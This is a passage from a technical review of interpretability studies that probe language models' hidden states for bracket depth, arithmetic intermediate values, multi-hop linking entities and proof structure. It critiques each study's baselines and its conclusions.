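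To test how the models track the top of the stack, one experiment masked a single link in the second layer's attention, so that a closing bracket could no longer attend to its opener. In the harder versions, this lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967, while masking a random link lowered it by 0.014. The random link is a weak control because it carries almost no attention, but the remaining accuracy can also be compared with chance. With the opener's link masked, accuracy was 4.6% with 20 bracket types, 3.3% with 30, and 2.2% and 2.7% in the two versions with 40, close to the 5.0%, 3.3% and 2.5% expected from guessing among the types.

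Activation patching located the same step. The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, which made the model get the matching closing bracket wrong, and then restored hidden states from the unchanged run one at a time. Restoring the state at the closing bracket repaired none of the errors when done before the second layer's attention and all of them when done after it. Only the first result is informative. The second is guaranteed, as the researchers point out, because everything after that point is a fixed function of the restored state.

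The contrast between depth and the top of the stack is less clear than it appears from these figures, because the type of a closing bracket depends only on its opener. A model could therefore have perfect long-distance accuracy without tracking depth. Measuring how accurately the model predicts when a string may end would be a fairer test of depth, since a string can end only at depth 0.

The removal test may also miss information that a model uses. When Sharma and colleagues removed the direction that their logistic probe had found for the top of the stack, accuracy fell far less than when they masked the attention link. But after attention fetches the opener, the opener's type can reach the output only through the hidden state, so the removal must have left enough of that information in other directions. Information about depth and distance could survive removal in the same way.

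They also report a test that supports the opposite conclusion. Attention computes its weights from a query vector q = W_Q h at the current position and a key vector k = W_K h at each earlier one. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct opener fell by 0.778 with 8 directions and by 0.890 with 32. They conclude that attention probably does use the geometry that the probes decode. The depth and distance probes read the output of the last layer, and removing a direction there can't affect the search for the opener because attention has already found it. It would help to know how much attention falls when random directions are removed from the queries and keys, given how much damage removing them from the hidden states did.

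These results all come from models with two layers and one head, on a task where a single earlier token gives the answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such a task may favor one sharp attention link over more distributed computation. Even on this task, training did not always lead to the same solution, as one further model did the matching in its first layer instead of its second. Sharma and colleagues also trained models of the same size on simple sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject despite up to three distracting nouns. Masking the link from verb to subject in the second layer cut accuracy to chance in three of four models, and the fourth failed only when they masked it in both layers.

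### Depth in a large model and in an untrained one

An overlapping group got a different result with a larger model and a task that depends on a hierarchy. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models a small tree and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. The nodes were numbered randomly, so the model had to work out the structure from the description. Their main model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason in writing. They decoded depth and distance from its hidden states at the nodes of the written answer, then removed the six directions the probes had used in layer 31. Accuracy on previously correct answers fell about as much as when they removed the six directions along which the hidden states vary most.

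That comparison leaves room for doubt, because the probes could use only the ten directions of greatest variance. Removing six dimensions from that part of the space would probably do damage whatever the probes were trained to decode. Dawes and colleagues also found that probes with access to more directions decoded the tree better, but removing the dimensions these probes found did proportionally less damage, which is weaker evidence that the model uses them.

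Their experiments on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, include a control with random directions. Another language model labeled which reasoning steps depend on which. Removing the distance directions lowered the reasoning model's score by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 2.75 for random directions. For a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. The effect of removing distance seems to depend on the task, so the null result for bracket strings is hard to generalize.

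Bracket depth can be read even from an untrained network. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on expressions such as "((6+2)-(3+7))". The arithmetic keeps only the last digit of each result, so 6 + 2 gives 8, 3 + 7 gives 0, and the whole expression equals 8. They trained separate networks to compute the expression's value, to compute the depth of its tree, or to rewrite it with each operator in front of its operands. They then tested whether a linear regression could predict value and depth from each network's final hidden state.

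| What the network learned | Correlation with value | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| To compute the value | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| To compute the depth | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| To rewrite the expression | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Depth is probably readable from the random network because deeply nested expressions tend to be long, and even random weights leave some trace of length in the final state. The value was readable only from the network that had learned to compute it, where the probe's correlation with depth was lower than in the random network. The network that rewrites expressions reproduces its input almost without error, so its final state must contain every digit and operator and therefore determine the value, but the regression failed to recover it. Because results wrap around at 10, no weighted sum of the copied digits gives the value, and the probe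 couldn't do the arithmetic itself.

### Which operation comes first

In "2 + 3 × 4", the multiplication comes first by convention, whatever the numbers are. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the hidden states at operator tokens in the first layer of LLaMA 3.2-3B to predict whether that operation should come first or second. The probe was right on 100% of the test set, which they take as strong evidence that the model represents operator precedence.

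A probe can score perfectly only if the test set leaves out pairs such as "2 × (3 + 4)" and "2 × 3 + 4". The multiplication is done after the addition in the first expression and before it in the second, but the text up to the "×" is the same, so the hidden state there is identical and no probe can label both correctly. In the paper's example pair, "(2+3)*4" and "(2*3)+4", the operation inside the brackets is always done first, so a probe can succeed by detecting whether a bracket has just opened or closed. The result is compatible with a representation of precedence, but a record of nearby brackets would be enough to produce it.

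They also intervened on the model by swapping individual coordinates between the hidden states of the "+" and the "×" in "3 + 4 × 5". They ranked the coordinates by how much each swap favored 35, the answer from ignoring precedence, over the correct 23, and then swapped the top-ranked ones together. In several expressions, this made the model give the intended wrong answer. But a search for coordinates that produce a particular number may well find some, even if they have no special connection to precedence. Running the same search for an unrelated wrong answer would show how easy that is.

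### One addition, layer by layer

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) uses linear probes to follow a single addition through LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The prompt has the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", and every probe reads the hidden state at its last token, just before the model writes the answer. This token has 33 hidden states, from layer 0 (its initial vector) to layer 32. The model gets 99.8% of three-digit additions and 84.6% of six-digit additions correct.

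Yan describes four stages. Applied to 66 + 75, with the layers found in the experiments, they are:

| Stage | What the probe or lens reads | For 66 + 75 | Layers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Larger number first, smaller first, or both equal | Smaller first | Peak near 10 for two-digit numbers, 14 for four-digit | 33% |
| Carries | Whether a column produces a carry | Ones: 6 + 5 = 11, carry 1. Tens: 6 + 7 + 1 = 14, carry 1 | Rise from 14, near ceiling by 19 | 50% |
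| Sum | Which of ten neighboring values is the sum | 141, out of 140 to 149 | Sharp rise at 16 to 19 | 10% |
| Result digits | Each digit of the result | 1, 4 and 1 | Plateau after about 28 | 10% |
| Output | Top token under the logit lens | "141" | 23 to 32, most often 29 | – |

The second stage consists of the carries and the sum. The carry probes used three-digit additions, and the sum probes used ranges such as 500 to 509. Peak accuracies were usually at least 95%, with a maximum of 99%.

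The order fits the idea that the model first parses the problem, then computes, then prepares its output. But the first stage involves more than notation. "23 + 45" and "45 + 23" have the same layout, so the probe can distinguish them only from information about which number is larger. By the definition used here, that information is reasoning content, though a simple kind.

The more serious question is which of these probes could succeed with copies of the digits. Let a₁ and a₀ be the tens and ones digits of the first number, and b₁ and b₀ those of the second. Then:

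carry from the ones column: a₀ + b₀ ≥ 10

carry from the tens column: 10(a₁ + b₁) + (a₀ + b₀) ≥ 100

A linear probe can compute both, because each is a weighted sum compared with a threshold. It can also find the sum if all the candidates lie within one range of ten, by adding the two numbers and picking the nearest candidate. The sharp rise between layers 14 and 19 may therefore mark where attention has brought both numbers to the last token in precise form, rather than where the model adds them. Running the same probes on a plain list of the digits would show how much the probes can do without the model's computation.

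The ones digit of an unrestricted sum is different because it wraps around, so the argument about XOR applies here too. The ten digit pairs whose sum ends in 0 use every first digit and every second digit once, and so do the ten pairs whose sum ends in 1. With the other digits held fixed, a linear rule working from copies gives both sets the same total score, so it can't separate them. The probe for the result's ones digit is therefore the one that copies alone can't explain, and its accuracy is at or near its best only in the last few layers.

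Yan also took the hundreds-digit probe trained on additions and applied it unchanged to subtractions and multiplications. Its accuracy peaked near 90% on subtractions and 80% on multiplications, where chance is 10%. A probe that had learned to add copied digits would give the wrong result for a subtraction, so this one must be reading something closer to the model's own answer.

The boundaries between the later stages are less certain. Each range of sums had 4,000 examples, while the digit probes had only 1,000 problems in total, and a probe with less data may need a clearer signal to work. The second-stage probe was also already reading a digit of the result, in an easier setting, because the candidates within a range such as 500 to 509 differ only in their ones digit. The logit lens results overlap with the third stage too. In about 54% of the test problems, the correct answer had become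 the top token by layer 28, around where the digit probes level off. It seems safer to say that the numbers reach the last token around the middle of the network and the result becomes readable in the final third.

Yan chose this model partly because its layers showed the clearest pattern among the models screened, and reports the same order of stages in three others, though at different layers. The study has no interventions, and Yan does not claim that one stage causes the next. The only intermediate values in a single addition are its carries, whereas chained problems with several variables have others.

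### One number in two notations

Changing the notation while keeping the value separates the two more directly. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, but did little better than guessing when the notations were mixed.

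The first set of probes were linear regressions that predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number from the hidden state at its last token. They were trained on both notations together. On Mistral-7B, the best probe had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%.

The R² is less impressive than it looks. The numbers had between two and nine digits, in equal shares. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a regression on digit count alone would have an R² of about 0.99. Digit count is a surface feature of ordinary notation, and in scientific notation the exponent gives it. The error is a better measure, because digit count alone would give a median error of nearly 60%. The probe must also have used the leading digits and combined them with the length roughly correctly.

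In a footnote, Yuchi and colleagues report a harder test. A probe trained on numbers in ordinary decimal notation had an R² of 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimal notation. Both figures should have stayed close to 1 if the model stored size along one direction regardless of notation. The probe trained on the mixture may have found a direction that works for both formats, but the others relied largely on features of the format they were trained on. A probe trained on scientific papers had a median error of 19.06% and an R² of 0.51 on numbers from such papers.

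A second set of probes used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number was larger. Yuchi and colleagues compared these predictions with the model's answers after it was shown one solved example, and with its answers after fine-tuning (further training) on the same 8,000 questions used to train the probes. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Own answer, one example | Own answer, fine-tuned | Probe |
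|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 98.9% |

The gap between the first and last columns is the basis for the title. The gap is real, but it compares a probe trained on 8,000 labeled examples with a model given one. With the same training questions, the models' own answers averaged 91.6%, against 96.4% for the probes, and Llama-3.1 did better than its probe. Some of the original failures also had little to do with numbers. Llama-2 and Mistral nearly always named the second number. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama-2 switched to whichever position held the correct answer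 there. All the models improved when given five examples instead of one.

It's also unclear whether the model or the probe compares the numbers. A linear probe with access to the logarithms of both numbers can subtract one from the other and check the sign. Yuchi and colleagues tested a version of this by comparing the sizes that their first set of probes had predicted. For numbers within about 15% of each other, the result was no better than chance. The direct comparison probe did much better on close pairs in four of the seven models, and they presume that these models compare the numbers internally. That is the natural reading, although the last token might instead hold more precise copies of the two sizes than the first probes could extract.

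They didn't edit hidden states while a model was answering, so they can't tell whether it uses the information the probe finds. They added the probe's error to the fine-tuning objective, which pushes the model to make the comparison easier to decode. Average accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%, with gains in six models and a small loss in Llama-3.1. The comparison also became easier to decode, as one would expect if the answer draws on the same information. But the extra objective also trains the model on the comparison itself, which could explain the gain in accuracy.

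### Notation and reasoning labels in the same models

The studies so far use different models and probes, so their scores for notation and for reasoning content aren't comparable. Ye and colleagues applied one method to both. They recorded the hidden states of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of each step in written chains of thought, and trained a logistic probe for each of three labels. In bracket problems, the label was the stack depth after the step, from 0 to 10. In GSM8K problems, it was the type of operation (addition, subtraction or multiplication). In PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was whether the final answer would be "true" or "false".

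The labels have 11, 3 and 2 classes, so comparing their raw accuracies is misleading. The figures in brackets are the accuracies rescaled so that guessing evenly among the classes gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100.

| Label | Even guessing | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama-3.1 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack depth | 9.1% | 81.1% (79) | 74.9% (72) | 82.0% (80) |
| Operation type | 33.3% | 81.8% (73) | 71.2% (57) | 74.2% (61) |
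| Truth value | 50.0% | 91.7% (83) | 91.8% (84) | 91.7% (83) |

On these numbers, the truth value, which looks most like reasoning, is the easiest to decode, and the operation type is the hardest. But uniform guessing is the wrong baseline if some labels are more common than others, and Ye and colleagues don't give the share of the most common label. This could matter a great deal for the truth values. Probes on three quite different models had almost exactly the same accuracy, as would happen if about 92% of the test labels were the same and each probe had learned to always predict that label.

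The depth and operation-type labels are also more alike than their names suggest, because both appear in the text of the written steps. A step states the depth ("Seen '{', stack depth is 2") or shows the operation as a symbol such as "×" or "−". A program that searched the step's text for the depth would be right nearly every time, while the probes are right 75 to 82% of the time. Their errors may reflect the small dataset, built from about 100 problems per task, more than what the hidden states contain.

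Of the probed labels, only the truth value is still unwritten at most of the steps where the probe is meant to predict it. However, every step in a chain has the same truth value, so if the steps are split randomly between training and test sets, the probe could identify the puzzle instead of the answer. Holding out whole puzzles would prevent this, and balancing the two answers would keep the probe from scoring well by favoring the more common one. For depth and operation type, the hidden states would have to be taken before the model writes the label.

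## Controlled experiments on the steps of multi-step problems

A model solving a chain of equations has to work out several values, and a researcher can look for each one in the hidden states at every token before the model writes it. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls reasoning explicit when a model writes its steps along with the answer, and implicit when it writes only the answer. Experiments on arithmetic, factual questions and logical proofs cover both kinds.

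### Chained equations

The longest problems in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) have this form:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?

The values are C = 3, B = 5 and A = 6. All three depend on the last "2" of the third equation, so the model can't have worked out any of them before reaching it. Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write its chain of thought, which restates each equation before solving it:

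A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, C = 3, B = 2 + C, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token, layer and variable. Each probe classified the variable's value as one of the ten digits, and was trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000. They counted a value as available from the first token at which the probe for any layer was more than 90% accurate.

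The study later appeared under a new title, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), with a different result. The table gives the highest accuracy any probe reached before the chain of thought began, for Qwen2.5-7B on five types of problem.

| Operations needed to get the value | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| None (the text states it) | 100% | 100% |
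| One | 99–100% | 36–51% |
| Two | 46–55% | 17–23% |
| Three | 25% | 18% |

The paper's 2024 version concludes that models solve the one-step parts of a problem before they start writing and do longer calculations during the chain of thought. The 2026 version concludes that models work out all the values they need while writing.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the 2026 version uses a harder test. Expressions such as "1 + 2" that occur in its training problems never occur in its test problems, whereas the 2024 version says only that no two problems are identical. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result (55 of each), so 10,000 training problems can contain nearly all of them many times. With a random split, a probe could score 99% by memorizing their results. Kudo and colleagues don't discuss the change, but the models, problem types and numbers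 of examples are the same in both versions.

Some of the lower figures probably mean that the probe found nothing. For A in the three-step problems, the best accuracy before the chain of thought was exactly 18.1% in five of the eight models with reported results. Different models are unlikely to agree so closely unless each probe learned to give the same digit every time, and that digit was correct in 18.1% of the test problems. For C, which takes one operation, accuracies range from 31% to 62%, so the probe can read some information about it from the hidden states. The hidden states could contain a partly computed result, or they could contain copies of the two digits, which the probe adds itself, often getting a neighboring number.

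Once the chain of thought is under way, nearly every value needed for the answer becomes readable with 100% accuracy. This must happen in any model that solves the problems correctly, because just before it writes the "3" in "C = 3", its last hidden state must produce that token through the unembedding matrix, which takes weighted sums as a linear probe does. The timing is more informative, because the probes' accuracy rises only a few tokens before the digit appears in the text.

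One problem type includes an equation that the answer doesn't need, as in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?". In the 2024 version, the probes read the unneeded C with 99.1% accuracy, and Kudo and colleagues described the models as computing everything by brute force. In the 2026 version, the accuracy is 43.7%, and they suggest that the model has an efficient mechanism that skips values it won't need. But in the same problems, the probes read B, which the answer needs, with only 47.7% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-32B, the probes read the unneeded value slightly better than the needed one (64.4% against 62.8%). So there is no sign that the models treat the two values differently before the chain of thought.

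### Patching the problem and the chain of thought

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching on two-step problems to find out which hidden states the answer depends on. If the model was solving "A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3", whose answer is 6, they replaced its hidden states for one equation, in four layers at a time, with states from "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4", whose answer is 7. They then counted how often the output changed to 7.

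In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing hidden states in the problem statement had little effect, while replacing those in the chain of thought often changed the answer. The model also relied mostly on what it had just written. Before writing the value of B, it relied on the copy of "B = 1 + 3" in its chain of thought and hardly at all on the original in the problem. When it then put B into the other equation, it relied on the "B = 4" it had just written. Replacing the states at "B = 1 + 3" no longer mattered, so the model apparently reused the written value instead of computing it again.

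The probes' 50% accuracy for one-step values left open whether the model had a rough result ready and used it later. Patching gave no sign of this in Qwen2.5-7B, but some other models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, showed a weak dependence on the problem statement. The first version of the study reported that early results indirectly affect the final answer.

However, the design favors the chain of thought in two ways. The chain of thought restates every equation, so the model never has to go back to the problem. The researchers also kept the rest of the written text fixed, so the old numbers stayed in the chain of thought even after they had replaced the hidden states in the problem. This is a fair test of whether the answer bypasses the chain of thought, but it can't detect whether the problem's hidden states influence what the model would have written, which Kudo and colleagues explicitly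 leave aside.

They also probed a shorter chain of thought that lists only results, such as "B = 5, A = 6". Before the chain of thought began, the best accuracy was 69.7% for B and 34.8% for A, compared with 50.5% and 17.9% for the full version. They see the same trend in both formats, but the higher accuracy with the shorter one suggests that how much a model works out in advance depends on how soon it has to write the result. Patching with the shorter format would be a better test of whether early results matter.

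### Answering without written steps

In the studies above, the model could put off the work until it wrote each step. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, had already looked for intermediate values when a model must give only the answer. The first version of his paper had a blunter title, *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step in Implicit Reasoning*. One of his problems is:

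E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1; what is A?

The values, in order, are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu kept all values between 0 and 19, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. He trained linear probes on 1,600 problems, using the hidden state of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The probes could read the given number (8) and the answer (9) in the later layers, but hardly any of the values in between, especially in longer problems. Yu concluded that the model may rely on experience to guess the answer instead of reasoning step by step.

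The model solved 65.2% of problems with five equations, which is hard to explain by guessing. Yu drew every value at random, so the answer depends on all five numbers and usually can't be determined if one is missing. The model must have combined them somehow, but it didn't have to compute the intermediate results 3, 5 and 10. The answer is also the sum 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, whose terms it could add in any order.

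Another of Yu's results makes the any-order explanation less likely. When he reversed the equations, so that "A = B − 1" came first and "E = 8" last, accuracy on the five-equation problems fell to 14.9%, although the sum stayed the same. This drop would make sense if the model keeps a running value as it reads, storing the 3 at the end of the second equation, the 5 at the end of the third, and so on. Those values would be in hidden states at earlier tokens, where Yu did not look. He also averaged each pair of neighboring layers and ran the model at 4-bit precision, both of which could hide a weakly stored value.

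Later work weakens Yu's conclusion for short problems. Kudo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" directly, and it was correct 77.8% of the time. Their probes read the unwritten B with up to 69.1% accuracy before the answer began, compared with 50.5% when the prompt called for a full chain of thought. Accuracy was 79.2% from the start of the answer onwards, but some of that may come from working backwards from the answer, since 6 − 1 gives 5. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues' logit lens results, described earlier, also point to unwritten intermediate values in many short expressions. All these problems have a single intermediate value, whereas Yu's negative finding applied to problems with more than one. None of these studies probed the earlier tokens of his longer problems, so the question is still open for those.

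Yu also probed a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained to answer without written steps, by gradually removing the steps from its training examples. In this version, the values did become readable one after another. The second value's readability began to rise sharply at layer 20 in problems with three equations and at layer 23 in problems with four. With five, the fourth and fifth values had not appeared by the last of the model's 32 layers. Accuracy fell accordingly, from 78.2% with three equations to 31.9% with four and 4.8% with five, which is about the level of guessing. The small tree-searching transformer in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) has a similar limit, because it climbs one level of the tree per layer.

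Yu attributes the contrast between his two models to training, but one is also ten times larger than the other. Learning to work in sequence didn't make the smaller model more reliable. Reversing three equations cut its accuracy from 78.2% to 13.7%, and the probes could recover only the given number afterward. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solved nearly all of the problems in any format when they could write out their steps.

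### Two-hop questions and the linking entity

In arithmetic, everything needed for an intermediate value is in the text. Factual questions with several steps also require the model to remember something. "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Thriller'?" is a two-hop question, because answering it takes two facts. The first leads from the song to Michael Jackson and the second from him to Katherine Jackson. Michael Jackson is the linking entity (many papers say "bridge entity"), which the question does not name. In general, a question with k hops starts from a subject e₀ and applies one relation after another:

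e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁), and so on up to the answer, eₖ

A probe can't construct a linking entity such as Michael Jackson from copied digits, as it might construct an intermediate result in arithmetic. But a model may have read about "Thriller" and his mother, Katherine Jackson, in the same passages so often that it can connect them directly.

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) applied the logit lens to two-hop questions and found the linking entity in the middle layers, before the answer appeared. The linking entity also appeared before the answer in one-hop questions that name it. Findings like these led to the idea that models complete hops one at a time, in successive groups of layers. If so, entities later in the chain should first become decodable in later layers.

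In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions with up to four hops, using GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They mainly used Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself describes a hidden state in words. They gave the model a prompt with a few short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and a placeholder at the end, then replaced the placeholder's hidden state with one from the question. If the model's continuation named an entity, they counted that entity as decodable from the state. They ran this three times per question and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

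The entity they decoded most frequently was often the first linking entity at the last token of the subject ("Thriller" in the example) and the final answer at the last token of the whole question. The next table compares these two entities in Llama 3, for questions where the model got both the full question and each separate fact right. The last column covers only those where both entities were decodable.

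| Hops | Average earliest layer of the first linking entity, at the subject | Average earliest layer of the answer, at the last token | Answer appeared in an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 69.8% |

The last column is based on 258, 185 and 116 questions. If the model answered all of these correctly, as in the main experiments, both entities were decodable in 42%, 56% and 42% of the correctly answered questions.

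For four hops, the order is the reverse of what the hop-by-hop account predicts. Information at the subject can only reach the last token in a later layer, so an answer that is really present at layer 4 cannot depend on a linking entity that first appears at layer 5 or 6. Liu and colleagues propose that the wording of the whole question can bring up a likely answer at the last token while a slower process recalls facts layer by layer at the subject, and that attention in the deeper layers then selects the answer from what the model has recalled. Because the first two processes are separate and happen at different tokens, they would not have to follow the order of the hops.

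The evidence for the reversal is thinner than the paper's title suggests. On average, the reversal appears only in Llama 3 on four-hop questions. In GPT-J, the first linking entity appears before the answer on these questions, at layer 5.4 on average compared with 9.5, although this is based on just 42 questions. The paper also reports no reversal on two-hop questions, which is true of the averages, but its appendix shows a reversal in 37.2% of individual cases.

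Patchscopes can also appear to detect an entity that the hidden state doesn't contain. A model that receives a state encoding only the song "Thriller" may continue with "a song by Michael Jackson", completing the first hop as it describes the state. The Llama 3 results are consistent with this explanation. In two-hop questions, the subject and the linking entity become decodable at almost the same layer (4.7 and 4.6), as they would if the model generated the linking entity while describing the subject.

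Accidental matches are a problem at the last token. Liu and colleagues note that states from early layers often produce random text, in which common countries and cities turn up by chance. If a question asks for an official language, a state that contains only the word "language" may produce "English". Since they record the earliest match over all layers, a single accidental match in an early layer can determine the result. To reduce this noise, they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The reversal for four hops survived but became very small under one version of the filter (5.8 against 5.9). This kind of filter can't remove accidental matches that come from the question's own wording. Counting how often the same outputs name the answer to a different question of the same type would show how many matches are accidental.

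They also tested whether the early answer affects the output. They ran each question once normally and once with random noise added to the subject, then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations at the last few tokens had more effect than those at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, they had much less effect than those at the subject. These early states therefore matter least in Llama 3, the model with the clearest reversal, which makes it doubtful that Llama 3 relies on the early answer even where its hidden states do contain it.

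### Proofs as graphs

A proof can branch, and one conclusion can support several others, so a simple chain doesn't describe it well. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) introduced MechanisticProbe, an early method for recovering such structures. It reconstructs the tree of reasoning steps from a model's attention weights, which number in the millions even for an input of 100 tokens. The method uses a simple probe so that the probe does not learn the task itself.

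In *LLMs Think with DAGs* (earlier titled *From Chains to DAGs*), Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) look for this structure in the hidden states. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by one-way links that never form a loop. Their main dataset, ProofWriter, consists of short lists of facts and rules, each with a statement to prove. One example starts with the fact that Fiona is cold, and the rules lead to the conclusion that she is nice.

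| Statement | Follows from | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona is cold | Given in the text | 0 |
| Fiona is green | Cold | 1 |
| Fiona is young | Green | 2 |
| Fiona is smart | Green and young | 3 |
| Fiona is red | Smart | 4 |
| Fiona is nice | Green and red | 5 |

A statement's depth is its place in the proof, measured along the longest path to the conclusion. The distance between two statements is the number of steps on the longest path between them. "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice" are 4 steps apart by this measure, even though a link also joins them directly.

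The model receives all the facts and rules followed by one statement, such as "Fiona is red". Let z be the average of the hidden states over the tokens of that statement. The depth probe has rank one, which means that it takes a single weighted sum:

depth score = w·z

Training adjusts w so that deeper statements get higher scores. For a statement u that is one level deeper than v, the loss is log(1 + exp(w·z_v − w·z_u)), which is small when u scores well above v. The distance probe takes a weighted sum of the absolute coordinate differences |z_u − z_v|. A third probe uses the same differences to predict whether a link joins the two statements.

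Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with three baselines. The first gave the model the statement without the facts and rules, the second replaced the hidden states with word counts (a "bag of words"), and the third shuffled the labels. The probes did much better than all three baselines. The first baseline still showed a weak signal, the second did worse, and the third scored at about chance. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes improved quickly through the early layers, peaked together around layer 25 of 40, and then declined slightly.

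The three probes are not fully independent. Zhong and colleagues' counts show a direct link in 90% of the test pairs that are one level apart, compared with 8 to 11% of pairs further apart. Using only the depths, and predicting a link between every two statements one level apart, would give an F1 score of about 0.86. (F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found.) The link probe may therefore be detecting mostly depth.

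The larger difficulty is that the model is given every conclusion as text. The researchers took "Fiona is red" from the finished proof, so the model did not have to derive it. The probe can establish that the hidden states place a written statement at roughly the right level of a proof. This is partly information about reasoning, since the statement alone doesn't reveal that it takes four steps to reach. But it doesn't show that the model would derive the statement, or that it has derived it before the words appear.

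A surface cue could also account for some of the ordering. Statements at depth 0 occur word for word in the list of facts, and derived statements usually do not, so a model that detects repeated sentences can separate the two groups. None of the baselines tests for this, because the statement-only baseline removes the facts and a weighted sum of word counts cannot check whether a whole sentence has occurred before. Including statements that don't follow from the facts would help. In the example, no rule leads to "kind", so "Dave is kind" has no depth, and a probe that confidently placed it in the middle of a proof would be detecting something other than depth.

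Zhong and colleagues also tracked the probes' output while models wrote out their own reasoning. In Qwen3-14B, the reconstructed graphs started out about equally good whether the model went on to get the problem right or wrong. They then improved steadily on the problems it got right and stayed nearly the same on those it got wrong. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the graphs were poor and barely improved with more text, and in the 1.7-billion version they improved only a little. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters started with better graphs, which kept improving. K2-Think, the largest model tested at 32 billion, is from outside the Qwen3 family, so the comparison within one family stops at 14 billion.

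One version of this analysis applied the probe only to tokens where the model itself had mentioned a step, which removes the objection about supplied text. However, models tend to write their conclusions in the order they reach them, so a probe that detected only how far into the text a statement occurs would still get many of the depths right. Comparing statements at similar positions, or shuffling labels among them, would control for this.

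The strongest claim is that the structure affects what the model does. Zhong and colleagues took 121 problems Qwen3-4B had got wrong and nudged the hidden states at the mentioned steps, early in the written reasoning, so that the probes' readings moved closer to the correct graph. They then let the model continue three times for each problem. Of the 363 continuations, 47 reached the right answer without nudges, 63 with one nudge, and 73 with three. On problems the model had originally got right, the totals hardly changed (332 without nudges and between 331 and 336 with them).

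The comparison lacks nudges of the same size in random directions. ProofWriter's answers are either true or false, so disrupting a wrong line of reasoning in any way has a fair chance of producing the right answer. The stable results on the other problems suggest that disruption isn't the whole explanation, but a model that is already reasoning soundly may be harder to disrupt. Each nudge's direction also comes from the correct proof, so it may carry information about the answer as well as the structure.

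### Decodability and the number of steps

Linear probes become less accurate with each additional operation needed to compute a value that the model has not yet written. Kudo and colleagues (2026) found that before Qwen2.5-7B begins its chain of thought, probe accuracy is 100% for values that need no operations, between 36% and 51% for values that need one, and close to the accuracy of guessing the most common digit for values that need two or more. With one operation, accuracy is higher in some other models, such as Qwen2.5-32B (up to 67%). Once the chain of thought reaches the value, the number of operations hardly matters, and the probes read A, which takes three, as well as they read C. In Yu's prompted model, the intermediate values became harder to read as the problems got longer, but the answer remained readable at the last token.

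Patchscopes gives the opposite trend for factual questions. As the number of hops in Liu and colleagues' questions rises from two to four, Llama 3's answer becomes decodable in earlier layers, but its accuracy falls. Among questions for which the model could recall every separate fact, it answered 59% correctly with two hops and 41% with three or four. The earlier answers therefore look more like associations or lucky matches than the results of a completed chain.

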